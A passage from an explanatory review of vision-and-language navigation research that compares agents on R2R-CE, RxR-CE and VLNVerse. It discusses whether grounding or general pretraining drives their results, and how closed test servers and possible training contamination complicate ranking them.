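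These scores are hard to rank precisely. The official R2R-CE test server closed in January 2026, according to *PoseVLN* (2026), so developers of new systems report results on validation routes, which they can test on as often as they like. RxR-CE scores may also cover different languages, since *GlanceNav* uses the 3,669 English validation episodes, while *Verify then Steer* (2026) describes the full set of 11,006 in three languages.

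### Has grounding replaced navigation data, or has pretraining?

GroundingVLN's results fit the view that better grounding can replace navigation data. Its agent learned from few routes, transferred well from R2R to RxR and lost accuracy when its object references were wrong. But its planner also handles much of what an agent would have to learn from routes, such as how to get around a table. To test this view properly, researchers would have to train the same system on different numbers of routes, with and without grounded reasoning, and see whether grounding reduces the number it needs.

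Results from general-purpose agents suggest instead that the useful scaling now happens in general pretraining rather than in navigation datasets. *C²Nav* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026) kept its navigation system fixed and changed only the model. Success was 31.0% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 44.0% with GPT-5.5. Opus 5.5 also improved on Opus 5. These comparisons show that the general model matters, but newer models also differ in their later training, so pretraining may not explain all of the improvement.

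Small-scale pretraining is evidently not enough. In *Structure over Reasoning*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-VL-4B did no better than chance at choosing which direction continued a route. Their system mainly uses the model to judge whether a view looks like the goal, and plans mostly with a map. On VLNVerse, a different benchmark, the system succeeded in 42.1% of episodes with step-by-step directions. A version that never stopped came within 3 metres of the goal in 77.4% of episodes. An agent can evidently get near most goals on VLNVerse while making little use of the directions, so a capable general-purpose model might also succeed partly by searching for the described destination.

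The two explanations are compatible, since GroundingVLN also starts from a pretrained model and learns from the written reasoning of a larger one. The systems differ in too many ways to separate the contributions:

| System | Navigation training | Sensors | Movement | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingVLN | 21,000 routes | Three views, depth | Planner | 4 billion |
| MemVLN | R2R and RxR routes | One view | Model chooses steps | 4 billion, plus a 1-billion geometry encoder |
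| Zhou and colleagues' best agents | None known | One view | Model chooses steps | Undisclosed |
| EmbodiedBrain | None known | Camera views, depth, map | Planner | Undisclosed |

The proprietary models have no known navigation data in their training, but Zhou and colleagues could not check whether the developers had trained them on these benchmarks. Reading R2R's instructions would probably help a model only a little, but practice in the same simulator could help a lot. Such practice could also have taught a model the usual routes and stopping places, even though the researchers gave it no navigation training.

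None of these studies reports a systematic test with the instruction removed or changed, and NavBind found that success rates poorly predict how models respond to such a change. NavBind's count of repeated actions doesn't require access to a model's probabilities, so researchers could use it to compare GroundingVLN, Qwen-RobotNav and the proprietary models at the same forks.
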